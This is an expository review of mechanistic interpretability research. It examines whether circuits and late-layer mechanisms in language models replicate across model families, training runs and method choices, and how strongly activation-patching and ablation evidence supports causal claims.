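The five models in the sign-error study settled on a sign at similar depths, but their late MLP blocks behaved differently. A regularity can therefore recur across models without having the same cause in each. Researchers often work out a mechanism in one small model, and the value of that work depends partly on how much of it applies to other models. Most studies that compare mechanisms across models concern attention heads and particular tasks, but the same problems arise for late-layer regularities.

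### Four kinds of sameness

A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so head 1 of layer 3 in one model has no natural counterpart in another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists other ways components could correspond. They might perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, appear at the same stage of training, interact with other components in the same way, or have similar weights. Trott regards a shared function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same.

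We can ask whether two models share a late-layer regularity, the depth at which it arises, the type of component that produces it, and the computation that component performs. The table shows three invented models in which the last layers lower the top token's probability from 0.9 to 0.7.

| Model | Depth | Component | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Layer 30 of 32 | MLP block | Enlarges the residual stream, so normalisation shrinks every logit |
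| B | Layer 30 of 32 | MLP block | Subtracts from the top token's logit |
| C | Layer 45 of 48 | Attention head | Subtracts from the top token's logit |

All three share the behaviour and the relative depth (94%). A and B also share the type of component, while B and C share the computation. Holding the final divisor fixed would remove the effect in A but not in B or C, so someone who measured only behaviour and depth would mistakenly count all three as replications of one finding.

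Depth is an unreliable guide to finding similar components, even between models with the same number of layers. *Beyond Patching* (2026) looked for attention heads that contribute to many tasks. These were mostly in the first three layers of GPT-2 Small, but in layers 9 and 10 of Pythia-160M, which also has 12 layers. The evidence that the Pythia heads affect the tasks was marginal. However, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found such heads in similar places, usually the first or second layer, in several Llama models and two Qwen models.

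### Four tasks in three models

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, applied the same procedure to three models that use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that otherwise resembles OLMo in design and training data. The four tasks were the name task, completing a range of years with a later year ("greater-than"), continuing a sequence such as the days of the week ("successor"), and recalling which of two people lives in which city ("variable binding").

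Xu chose heads by where they attend. In the name task, name-mover heads attend from the last token to the correct name, while "S-Inhibition" heads attend to the repeated name. Previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, were candidates in every task. Xu replaced each group's outputs with averages and measured the change in accuracy. The table shows the group Xu identifies as the main cause in each case, with the change in percentage points.

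| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | Previous-token heads, −82 | S-Inhibition heads, −32 | Name-mover heads, −18 |
| Greater-than | Heads attending to the starting year, −69 | Heads attending to the starting year, −1 | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Successor | Heads attending to the latest item, −38 | Heads attending to the latest item, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
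| Variable binding | A mixed group, −16 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

Xu's conclusion that no two of these twelve cells share a main cause at a comparable strength is slightly too strong, because OLMo and OLMoE both lost about 41% of their original accuracy on variable binding when previous-token heads were removed. If we ignore strength, the main type of head is the same in 3 of the 12 possible pairings of models within a task. This is little agreement for models that all do most of these tasks well, and there was none on the name task.

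Some of the disagreement depends on the measure. In OLMoE, removing the S-Inhibition heads left accuracy on the name task unchanged but cut the correct name's lead from 3.95 to 0.95. On the greater-than task, OLMoE's previous-token heads matter slightly more by accuracy, but the heads attending to the starting year matter slightly more by logit difference (2.33 against 2.21).

As a control, Xu removed ten random sets of heads from the same layers as the chosen ones. OLMoE's name-mover heads stood out clearly, since removing the random sets lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points on average. OLMo's successor heads stood out much less, because they were all in layer 0, where removing random sets of five heads lowered accuracy by an average of 57.5 points.

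The table of ten-set controls covers only three of the four tasks and leaves out the previous-token heads, where the study found its largest effect, an 82-point drop in Pythia. This gap matters because Pythia's previous-token heads are in layers 1 to 7, and one random set from layers 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 caused a 73-point drop on the successor task. Xu also tested only one trained copy of each model. The study tested no MLP blocks, so it doesn't address whether heads or MLP blocks matter more.

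### Causes, correlates and interferers

A head can have the expected attention pattern without helping the model do the task. Xu calls a group of heads a cause if removing it does at least three times as much damage as removing random heads, a correlate if removing it makes little difference, and an interferer if removing it improves performance.

Xu uses Pythia's name-mover heads as an example of a correlate. The strongest one attends to the correct name about 20 times as much as to the repeated name. Yet removing the top five raised accuracy by 7 points, about one standard deviation from the average for random sets of heads. Xu suggests that earlier heads have already determined the answer by this depth, and that the name-mover heads attend to the correct name as a result.

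The name-mover heads may still be a cause of the behaviour, even though they look like a correlate when removed alone. Removing only the S-Inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 33 points. Removing both groups lowered it by 53 points and made the model prefer the repeated name on average. The name-mover heads therefore seem to contribute about 20 points when the S-Inhibition heads are missing, as backup heads would.

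The clearest case of heads interfering with a task was variable binding in Pythia. Removing the five heads that attended most to the relevant city raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of them attend mainly to the first token of any text, and Xu thinks their output was competing with the information the model needed. Excluding such heads from the search produced the mixed group in the table, and removing that group did harm performance. The same exclusion failed in OLMo, where three of the heads that attend mainly to the first token helped with the task, so a filter that works in one model can exclude the real causes in another.

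### Checking that the behaviour is the same

Comparing which components cause a behaviour in different models makes sense only if the models share that behaviour. Xu states that GPT-2 Small can't do the name task. That would be surprising, because Wang and colleagues worked out the original circuit in that model. Xu's evidence is that GPT-2 Small ranked the correct name first among all tokens on 13% of prompts and above the repeated name on 57%.

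The 13% means little, since a model can rank "the" first and still prefer the correct name to the repeated one. OLMoE ranked the correct name first on only 59% of prompts but above the repeated name on 99.6%. The 57% is a more serious conflict because it is close to chance, whereas Gong and colleagues measured an average lead of 2.57 for the correct name on their version of the task. The model's size probably isn't the reason either, since *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports an average lead of 3.79 in Pythia 160M, a model only slightly larger.

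The prompts may explain the conflict. Xu chose words that are single tokens for Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, but GPT-2 has a different tokenizer, which might split some of them. Until someone checks this, the 57% is better treated as a result about those prompts than as evidence that GPT-2 Small fails the task.

### Name-suppressing heads in several models

Older work found more agreement within one model family. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) examined the name task in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In these models, name-mover and copy-suppression heads together scored above 70% on a measure that compares the effect of ablating them with that of ablating every component that could act at the same step. Individual heads gained and lost these roles during training. One head in Pythia-160M became a name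 mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion, but the model kept doing the task in the same general way.

Tigges and colleagues' result seems to contradict Xu's finding that Pythia's name-mover heads hardly matter. But Tigges and colleagues only counted heads that passed a functional test and affected the logit difference, whereas Xu selected heads by attention alone. Tigges and colleagues also measured name-mover and copy-suppression heads as a group, and Xu also found a large effect when removing name-mover and S-Inhibition heads together. The two studies may differ more in which heads they count as name-movers than in what they found about Pythia.

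The same computation can have opposite effects in different models. In GPT-2 Small, copy-suppression heads lower the correct name's logit and hurt performance, while in the Pythia models they mostly lower the repeated name's logit and improve performance. The heads act similarly in both cases, but their effect on performance depends on which tokens the rest of the network has promoted.

Dahiya and Blondin looked for the head that most suppresses the repeated name in three Pythia models. They replaced each head's output with its average and chose the head whose replacement most reduced the correct name's lead. They then measured how much this head attends to the second mention of the repeated name and how much its output lowers that name's logit.

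| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | L8H9 | L12H12 | L11H0 |
| Depth | 75% | 54% | 75% |
| Attention to the second mention | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Push on the repeated name's logit | −6.2 | −2.1 | −7.3 |
| Reduction in the correct name's lead | 2.66 | 1.76 | 1.59 |

Every model has some head with the largest effect, so finding one in each would prove little. The match is convincing because the two further measurements show that all three heads attend to the repeated name and lower its logit. Matching the heads by layer number would have failed, and even matching them by relative depth would have been misleading for the 410M model.

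Early in training, all three models went through a period in which they preferred the repeated name. At the worst point in Pythia 160M, the correct name trailed the repeated one by 0.75 on average. Other heads were already copying the repeated name to the output, but L8H9 gave that name's second mention less than 1% of its attention. A thousand training steps later, this had risen to 85% and the model was recovering. Replacing only L8H9's weights in the early model with those of the mature head moved the correct name from 0.75 behind to 0.85 ahead. Across the three models, such transplants closed 35–68% of the gap between early and final performance.

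This is unusually good evidence that corresponding heads have the same function in models of different sizes, but it covers only one family of models trained on the same data. In two GPT-2 models trained separately, suppression also developed late, though in different heads. Dahiya and Blondin interpret this as a shared pattern of development and don't claim that the models share a circuit.

Two studies of the same model can also disagree. L11H0 is the strongest suppressing head in Pythia 1B by this test, but it isn't among the five S-Inhibition heads that Xu selected in that model for the same task. The methods differ, and one model may contain several circuits that explain a behaviour equally well. So when studies of two models find different heads, differences between the models may not be the reason.

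### Retrained copies of the same model

Retraining the same model design from a different random starting point shows how much its components vary when nothing else changes. Gurnee and colleagues found that only 1–4% of neurons had close counterparts across such runs. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested attention heads in 26 small designs with up to 124 million parameters, training 5 or 50 copies of each. They compared each head's attention patterns with those of every head in the same layer of another copy and recorded the highest similarity.

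Heads in early and late layers had closer matches in other copies of the model than heads in the middle layers did. In one 8-layer design, average similarity fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.7 in layer 5. But heads within an early or late layer also resembled one another more, which makes a head there more likely to have a close match in another copy, even if no single head in that copy has its particular role. The closer matches in late layers therefore may not mean that the same heads produce late-layer regularities in different copies.

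The comparison also doesn't measure what a head writes. Two heads that both attend to "Paris" would score as perfectly similar even if one raised its logit and the other lowered it. Removing heads one at a time suggested that the less stable ones mattered relatively more in later layers, although the correlations were small and noisy. Late heads are therefore not necessarily interchangeable between copies.

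Trott examined nine training runs of each of four Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. Strong previous-token heads appeared after roughly 2 billion training tokens, but their layer varied more than their timing. In the smallest model, for example, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only attention, so it is unknown whether these heads affect predictions in the same way.

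### Factual recall and competing answers

Differences between model families are larger and include the type of component responsible. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) added noise to the subject of a factual prompt, then restored the original output of one component at a time. Restoring early MLP blocks was the most effective way to recover the correct answer in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, while restoring early attention was most effective in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model of the same size.

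A second test by Choe and colleagues only partly supported this. They restored the model's state but kept one type of component at its noisy output. In GPT-2 XL and Llama, keeping the early MLP blocks noisy removed much of the benefit, as expected. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, keeping early attention noisy changed little. They conclude that the second test failed to suppress attention properly, and report that zeroing the outputs of five consecutive layers again pointed to attention. But early attention could also be sufficient to restore a fact without being necessary, if the information can take another route.

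The DeepSeek model is a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek's outputs, so the two count as one exception. The paper suggests that architecture is responsible, but this is unclear because Llama and Qwen share most of their design and differ in their training. Still, the result shows that a conclusion about heads and MLP blocks drawn from GPT-2 and Llama can fail in another model family.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated a study of prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can answer "Apple" from memory or copy "Google". They confirmed that in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 6.9B, attention contributes more to the outcome than MLP blocks do, and that a few heads dominate. Multiplying two GPT-2 heads' attention to the false answer by five raised the share of factual answers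 from 5% to 46%. One of the two was L10H7, the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues studied, so the increase probably came from suppressing "Google".

The finding about a few dominant heads didn't carry over to Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off the head that most favoured the false answer, or strengthening two that favoured the true one, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. The behaviour may depend on more heads in Llama. But Dotsinski and colleagues chose the heads by their direct contributions to the logits, which can miss heads that act through later components. They acknowledge that their method may have missed the important heads.

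The important heads also varied with the topic. Over half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers, where the product's name often contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". Strengthening the two GPT-2 heads made factual answers win in only three subject categories, all related to vehicles, computers or telecommunications. If the important heads vary this much by topic within one model, testing models on different prompts could easily make the models appear to differ.

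One proposed explanation for differences between families is grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the matrix that extracts information from earlier positions. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three Qwen2.5 models that use it with three Pythia models that don't. Removing one head was enough to do at least 80% of the possible damage to the name task in every Qwen model, while the Pythia models required removing two to five. To do the same damage to copying a repeated sequence, 22 and 28 heads had to be removed from the two larger Pythia models, compared with two to six from the Qwen models.

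These results don't establish that the attention design is the cause. In the two larger Qwen models, the decisive head for the name task was in layer 0. Xu found in other models that removing almost any few heads from that layer is destructive, but Venkatesh took the random controls from other layers. If removing a head meant zeroing the information it shares with other heads, a single removal would disable six heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Pythia-160M's baseline lead for the correct name was also only 0.29, compared with the 3.79 that Dahiya and Blondin measured, so the prompts may barely have elicited the behaviour.

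Venkatesh notes that the two families also differ in training data and tokenizers. Llama 3.1 8B is a partial counterexample because it uses grouped-query attention, but its heads seemed less specialised than those in Pythia 6.9B.

### The same behaviour without attention

A training experiment shows that even the type of component can't be inferred from behaviour. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks to complete patterns of arbitrary tokens. The first group of tokens sets the pattern, so the answer is "moon" after "cat dog dog, sun moon" (ABB) and "sun" after "cat dog cat, sun moon" (ABA).

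One test of whether a network had learned the rule in the abstract used the average difference between its internal states on ABA and ABB prompts. When this difference was added to a new prompt's state at every layer, a standard transformer switched 100% of the time to the answer that the other rule would give. So did a network made only of MLP layers, in all five training runs.

When the training data always used the same tokens for the same role, so that a network could succeed by memorising them, the transformer's switching rate fell from 98% to almost zero, and the attention-free network's rate fell similarly. Li and Webb conclude that varied training data matters more than architecture, although the transformer learned the task about twice as fast.

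An attention-free network can therefore have the same behaviour as a transformer and respond in the same way to an intervention on its internal state, so neither the behaviour nor the response is enough to attribute the behaviour to attention heads. This result also doesn't show that MLP blocks produce the behaviour in trained transformers, because the attention-free network received all the tokens as a single long vector, whereas an MLP block in a transformer depends on heads for information about other tokens. In Li and Webb's own transformer, three heads in one layer carried the rule.

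The models may also use different computations despite their matching switching rates. In the transformer, the intervention changed the state at one token position, while in the attention-free network it changed the whole state, which is a less specific test. Li and Webb say they don't know how the attention-free network represents the rule. Their transformers also reproduced only part of the mechanism previously found in large language models, so the experiment can't show what those models use.

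Whether a late-layer regularity requires moving information between positions can help narrow down which type of component is responsible. If the last layers lower a word's logit because the word appeared earlier in the text, a head must have moved that information to the last position at some point. If they only reduce confidence in the leading token, the last position may already hold everything required, so either a head or an MLP block could be responsible.

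### What a comparison between models requires

Researchers should run the same test in every model, on prompts where all the models show the regularity to a similar degree. When they jointly remove late heads, or late MLP blocks, to study a late-layer regularity, they should use the same replacement values and measure in every model. If accuracy and logit difference give different results, as in OLMoE, they should report both.

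Researchers comparing models should match components by function instead of layer number. They should select a component by its effect and then check properties that played no part in the selection, as in the work on name-suppressing heads. A late MLP block might qualify as a match if removing it has the expected effect, it lowers the scores of the same kind of token on new prompts, and it responds in the same way when earlier components change.

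Researchers need independent training runs to distinguish a difference between model designs from ordinary variation between runs. Suppose late MLP blocks account for 60% of a regularity in one model and 45% in another. If retraining the first model gives 40%, 55% and 65%, the difference between the two designs could easily be due to chance. Few large models have published repeat runs, so this comparison is often impossible. Researchers can at least avoid counting a model and its fine-tuned or distilled versions as independent cases.

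Finally, researchers should report the models in which the attribution fails. Success in five out of five models doesn't establish that an attribution is general, because one that held in only 55% of models would still hold in all five about 5% of the time if the models were chosen at random. In practice, researchers choose models with open weights and convenient software, and these are often closely related. One well-tested exception can therefore be more informative about an attribution's scope than several further successes in the same family.

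## Whether the evidence can single out one explanation

A test on one model can give a clear result without identifying the cause, because different causes can produce the same result. Suppose Paris leads Lyon by 1 in a model's output, and ablating the last MLP block raises the lead to 2. The block might be lowering Paris's logit, or enlarging the residual stream so that the final normalisation shrinks every logit. In the earlier three-token example, both effects cut Paris's lead over Lyon by the same amount, but only the shrinking also cut Lyon's lead over Rome.

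An explanation is identifiable if the test results would have been different under any rival explanation. Measuring Paris's lead over Lyon isn't enough to identify the right explanation here, but also measuring Lyon's lead over Rome rules out one of the candidates. Whether an explanation is identifiable therefore depends on which tests researchers run and which rivals they consider.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

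Nobody can list all the rival explanations of a behaviour in a large language model, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to make this possible. They trained one, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking separately for "A without B" and "B without A" and accepting either.

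One study listed every possible circuit in a network and ran each one with the rest of the network deleted. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR without error. The study then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. Multiple interpretations are possible because the same set of activations can fit more than one.

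| Inputs | Activation | Interpreted as OR (cut-off 0.5) | Interpreted as AND (cut-off 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could carry out the intermediate steps. Their intervention test copies an intermediate value from the algorithm's run on one input into its run on another, does the same with the corresponding neurons in the network, and checks that the algorithm and the network still give the same output. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different placements of their steps in the network between them, so a perfect score didn't determine which algorithm the network used.

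As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations the circuit search found rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by one dispensable neuron count as separate explanations. But the two XOR algorithms really are different. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that networks this small are very unlike language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

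### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 on the name task. They trained a filter to keep as few connections between components as possible while preserving accuracy, then trained another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. With all connections outside the circuit set to zero, the model still ranked the correct name above the incorrect one on every prompt, for both circuits. After 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in all the circuits.

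The overlap of 96 connections is small, but it is about twice the 46 or so that two circuits of this size would share by chance. The accuracy criterion is also easy to meet, since the correct name only has to score higher than the wrong one. When Chen and colleagues used a related method and required circuits to match the model's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap between two circuits rose from 6% to 34%. They attribute the rise to connections that preserve the overall output without serving the task. Whatever the reason, requiring circuits to reproduce more of the behaviour leaves fewer candidates. This is encouraging for regularities such as a late fall in confidence, which involve the whole distribution.

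They also found a circuit with only three connections, running from the input to the first MLP block, from there to attention head L10H7, and from the head to the output. On its own, it ranked the correct name above the wrong one on 86.7% of prompts. L10H7 is the copy-suppression head, which lowers the logits of words it attends to. In this circuit, the MLP block feeds only the part of the head that determines what it writes, so nothing in the circuit controls where the head attends. The head probably attends equally to every position and lowers each name's logit in proportion to how often the name appears. The wrong name appears twice, so its logit falls further than the correct name's. If this is right, the circuit solves the task by a shortcut, and its success in isolation is little evidence of how the intact model does it.

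Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Chen and colleagues conclude that no single connection is indispensable. But the three connections form one chain, so removing any one should break it. The drop in accuracy after a second removal suggests that the connections also matter through other routes, which the experiment doesn't trace.

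### Different circuits, same mechanism?

Two circuits with few connections in common could still be incomplete descriptions of the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. Only the frequency of the words in the training data varied. The team extracted 75 circuits with ACDC, which deletes a connection whenever doing so barely changes the output.

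In the largest model, the average overlap between two circuits was 0.385 for words of similar frequency and 0.366 for words of different frequency. The circuits therefore differed greatly, but word frequency accounted for little of the difference. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range weren't specialised for that range. Adding them to the connections common to all conditions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on words in that range and 73 points on other words.

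The team also swapped internal states between prompts with common and rare words. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time. To check whether this procedure could detect separate mechanisms, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules, either copying from the prompt or ignoring it and recalling a memorised pairing. The procedure detected the difference between the two rules.

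The circuits weren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), however, found that explanations of how GPT-2 Small performs the name task often changed with the researcher's choices. Mahale kept the model and task fixed and varied choices including the type of ablation, the measure of success and the cut-off for circuit size. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. Mahale then described each circuit by which layers dominate and how many components are involved. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different descriptions 73.2% of the time. The most common description was many components concentrated in early layers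 (41.1%), followed by a few components concentrated in late layers (28.5%).

These two statements can both be true, although Mahale regards them as contradictory. The ten strongest connections in a model could be mostly late, while the 10,000 strongest in the same ranking are mostly early. A fairer comparison uses circuits of equal size and ignores the number of components. Even then, 27% of pairs disagreed about whether early, middle or late layers dominate, compared with 38% for random circuits. This is a serious problem for attributing a behaviour to late layers, because defensible choices of method can change even which part of the network appears responsible.

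Mahale also argues that the circuits aren't interchangeable, because they make mistakes on different prompts. The argument relies on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. If two circuits are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of prompts (0.9² + 0.1²), and kappa will be 0. The average kappa in this study was 0.015.

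The two studies mostly measure different things.

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | How common the words were | The researcher's choices of method |
| Circuit accuracy | At least 80% of the model's own, in the four larger models | From 51% to 95%, rising with circuit size |
| Test of shared function | Accuracy on other words, and swaps of internal states | Whether circuits fail on the same prompts |

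A third of Mahale's circuits have only ten connections, and the smallest circuits choose the correct name barely more often than chance. A circuit that can't do the task isn't a rival explanation of how the model does it. But this is only part of the answer, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the large, accurate circuits.

The circuits in the other study might also fail Mahale's standard. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits in the larger models agreed on 78–93% of examples. Given average accuracies of 86–96%, unrelated errors would produce agreement of about 76–92%, so the reported agreement is weak evidence that the circuits are interchangeable. But unrelated errors don't prove that the mechanisms differ, because two copies of one mechanism that are missing different connections could also fail on different prompts.

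The state swaps are better evidence, and they concern how the model handles common and rare words, which Mahale didn't test. A model could therefore copy all words in much the same way even if any one extracted circuit is an unreliable description of how it does so. Applying both tests to the same set of accurate circuits would show whether any conflict remains.

Part of the variation depends on what a researcher counts as including a component. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the connections common to all conditions, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points lower than when they kept every outgoing connection of the components involved. A claim that a late MLP block matters is therefore much easier to support than a claim about which later components use its output.

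### One circuit, several mechanisms

A single circuit can also combine mechanisms that the model uses on different prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrated this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, using an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and two unrelated tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box. They scored circuits on a scale where 0 is performance with everything ablated and 1 is the full model's performance. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. But a circuit extracted from an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of its connections, 28% were in both original circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit.

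They then compared variants of the same task, such as sentences with two people and with three. In 43 of 136 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits transferred, and in seven neither did. One-way transfer may mean only that one mechanism includes the other, so the seven pairs are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. But each circuit contained only the top 5% of connections, and some that mattered for the other variant may have fallen just below the cut-off. The proportions may not hold more generally, because 101 of the 136 pairs came from the box task.

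Averaging a regularity over many prompts can make separate mechanisms look like one. If late heads lower the top token's lead on factual questions and late MLP blocks do so in ordinary prose, an analysis of both together will attribute the effect to a single mechanism involving heads and MLP blocks. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by their individual attributions before extracting circuits. This separated the variants in the seven clearest cases, but for the other pairs it wasn't consistently better than random grouping.

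### Controls that test a specific rival

A common way to attribute a behaviour to specific neurons is to remove them and see whether the behaviour changes. The company Goodfire, for example, changed Qwen3-32B's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba" by removing 18 neurons, while removing 18 random neurons had no such effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) examined what such a demonstration can establish by testing how much of a group is necessary. The study used groups of 12 neurons in models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each group has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

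One group of 12 neurons came from Qwen3-0.6B answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the correct option's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effect carried over to rephrased and new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons may therefore not help to retrieve capitals, although the zeroing results would usually be good evidence that they do.

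One explanation fits the results of both interventions, although Yavuz describes them as disagreeing completely about the same neurons. The neurons' activations stayed close to about 2.5, typically varying by only 0.12 from question to question. The neurons therefore seem to supply a constant signal that the model depends on, rather than information about any particular capital. Zero ablation can distinguish this role from retrieval only when combined with the other intervention.

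In a second experiment, the models answered two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. When Yavuz copied in the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is, the model ranked the intermediate answer, "Simba", above the correct one, "Scar". Similar switches occurred in 28 of 32 cases across three models, and never with random neurons.

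The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that switched the answer had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the answer. This was true in 13 of the 15 cases where the correct answer's original lead was below 4, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results. Still, more subsets should be able to reverse a narrow lead than a wide one, so whether a component appears unique depends partly on how close the model was to changing its answer. The search covered only 12 preselected neurons, so there may have been more alternatives outside the group.

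In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) proposes a more general control, which removes the information an intervention supposedly carries but matches the intervention as closely as possible in other relevant respects. Researchers must then measure and report whatever they couldn't match, such as the size of the change to the model's internal state. The experiments used multiple-choice questions with an added sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This sentence made three models choose that option 64–68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh tested whether the models also used the expert's supposed choice when explaining their answers afterwards.

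Eftekharizadeh found a direction in a model's internal state that represented which option the sentence had named, then changed the state along it. In the model with the largest effect, this had more effect than changing the state along a random direction with matched geometry. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels and repeated the whole fitting procedure, the new direction reproduced 61–76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on which option the sentence had named, and comparison with a random direction alone would not have shown this. A researcher who finds a "wrong-answer direction" in a late MLP block could run the same check by shuffling which answers count as wrong and fitting the direction again.

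### The wording that each kind of evidence permits

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims using a three-step ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first step, association, covers what occurs together; the second, intervention, covers what happens on average when a researcher changes something; and the third, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence from one step doesn't support a claim on a higher step. The table uses invented evidence to apply the ladder to the claim that the MLP block in a model's last layer suppresses the top token.

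| Step | Evidence | Wording it permits | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Across 500 prompts, the top token's lead falls further when the block's direct attribution to it is more negative | "The block's contribution is more negative on prompts where the lead falls further" | "The block makes the lead fall" |
| Intervention | Resampling the block's output from unrelated prompts raises the lead by 0.8 on average, against at most 0.1 for seven other late blocks | "Resampling this block's output raises the lead by 0.8 on average on these prompts" | "This block is the suppression mechanism" |
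| Counterfactual | On one prompt, the lead is 2. With the block's output set to its average and the final divisor held fixed, it is 3 | "On this prompt, the lead would have been 3 with the block's average output and the same divisor" | "The block lowers the lead on other prompts too" |

An explanation that reaches a higher step may still not be the only one. In all three rows, another component might have an equally large effect, and ruling that out requires separate tests.

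Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable in practice. This is too pessimistic in one respect, because researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt with one output changed, which nobody can do with a patient or an economy. The harder problem, which they also raise, is deciding what to hold fixed. In the earlier worked example, removing a head lowered Paris's lead by 1 if a later MLP block could respond and by 3 if the researcher held that block at its original output. Both figures are correct, but they measure different counterfactual effects, so researchers have to specify which one they are claiming.

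In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could read about half as claiming more than the evidence supported. The figure depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked at whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Claims based on activation patching assume, among other things, that the proposed circuit contains all the relevant routes, that the patch doesn't activate a route the model normally leaves unused, and that the chosen metric captures the behaviour. They report that none of 30 papers had a section devoted to such assumptions.

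This number is weak evidence. Lin and Liu selected the papers deliberately, not at random, and the two people who classified them saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they couldn't tell whether a paper had a dedicated section on its assumptions. A separate audit searched the main texts of ten papers and also found no such section, though six of the papers discussed their assumptions in part. The audits support the conclusion that a dedicated section is not standard practice, but they don't show that researchers ignore the issue.

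### Models built to contain a known answer

Researchers can also test a method on a model whose mechanism they already know. InterpBench (2024) is a collection of small transformers trained to implement circuits specified in advance, and a method scores well if it recovers those circuits. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) relies more on ordinary pretrained models, which have no specified circuit to compare against, and gives higher scores for circuits that preserve performance with few components.

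Chen and colleagues object that both approaches assume there is one correct circuit. This is a bigger problem for rewarding small circuits, because their own three-connection circuit is about as small as a circuit can be, yet it may succeed by a shortcut. In a purpose-built model, the intended circuit is a real mechanism that a good method should find, but scoring methods by their overlap with it could still penalise a method for returning another circuit that works equally well.

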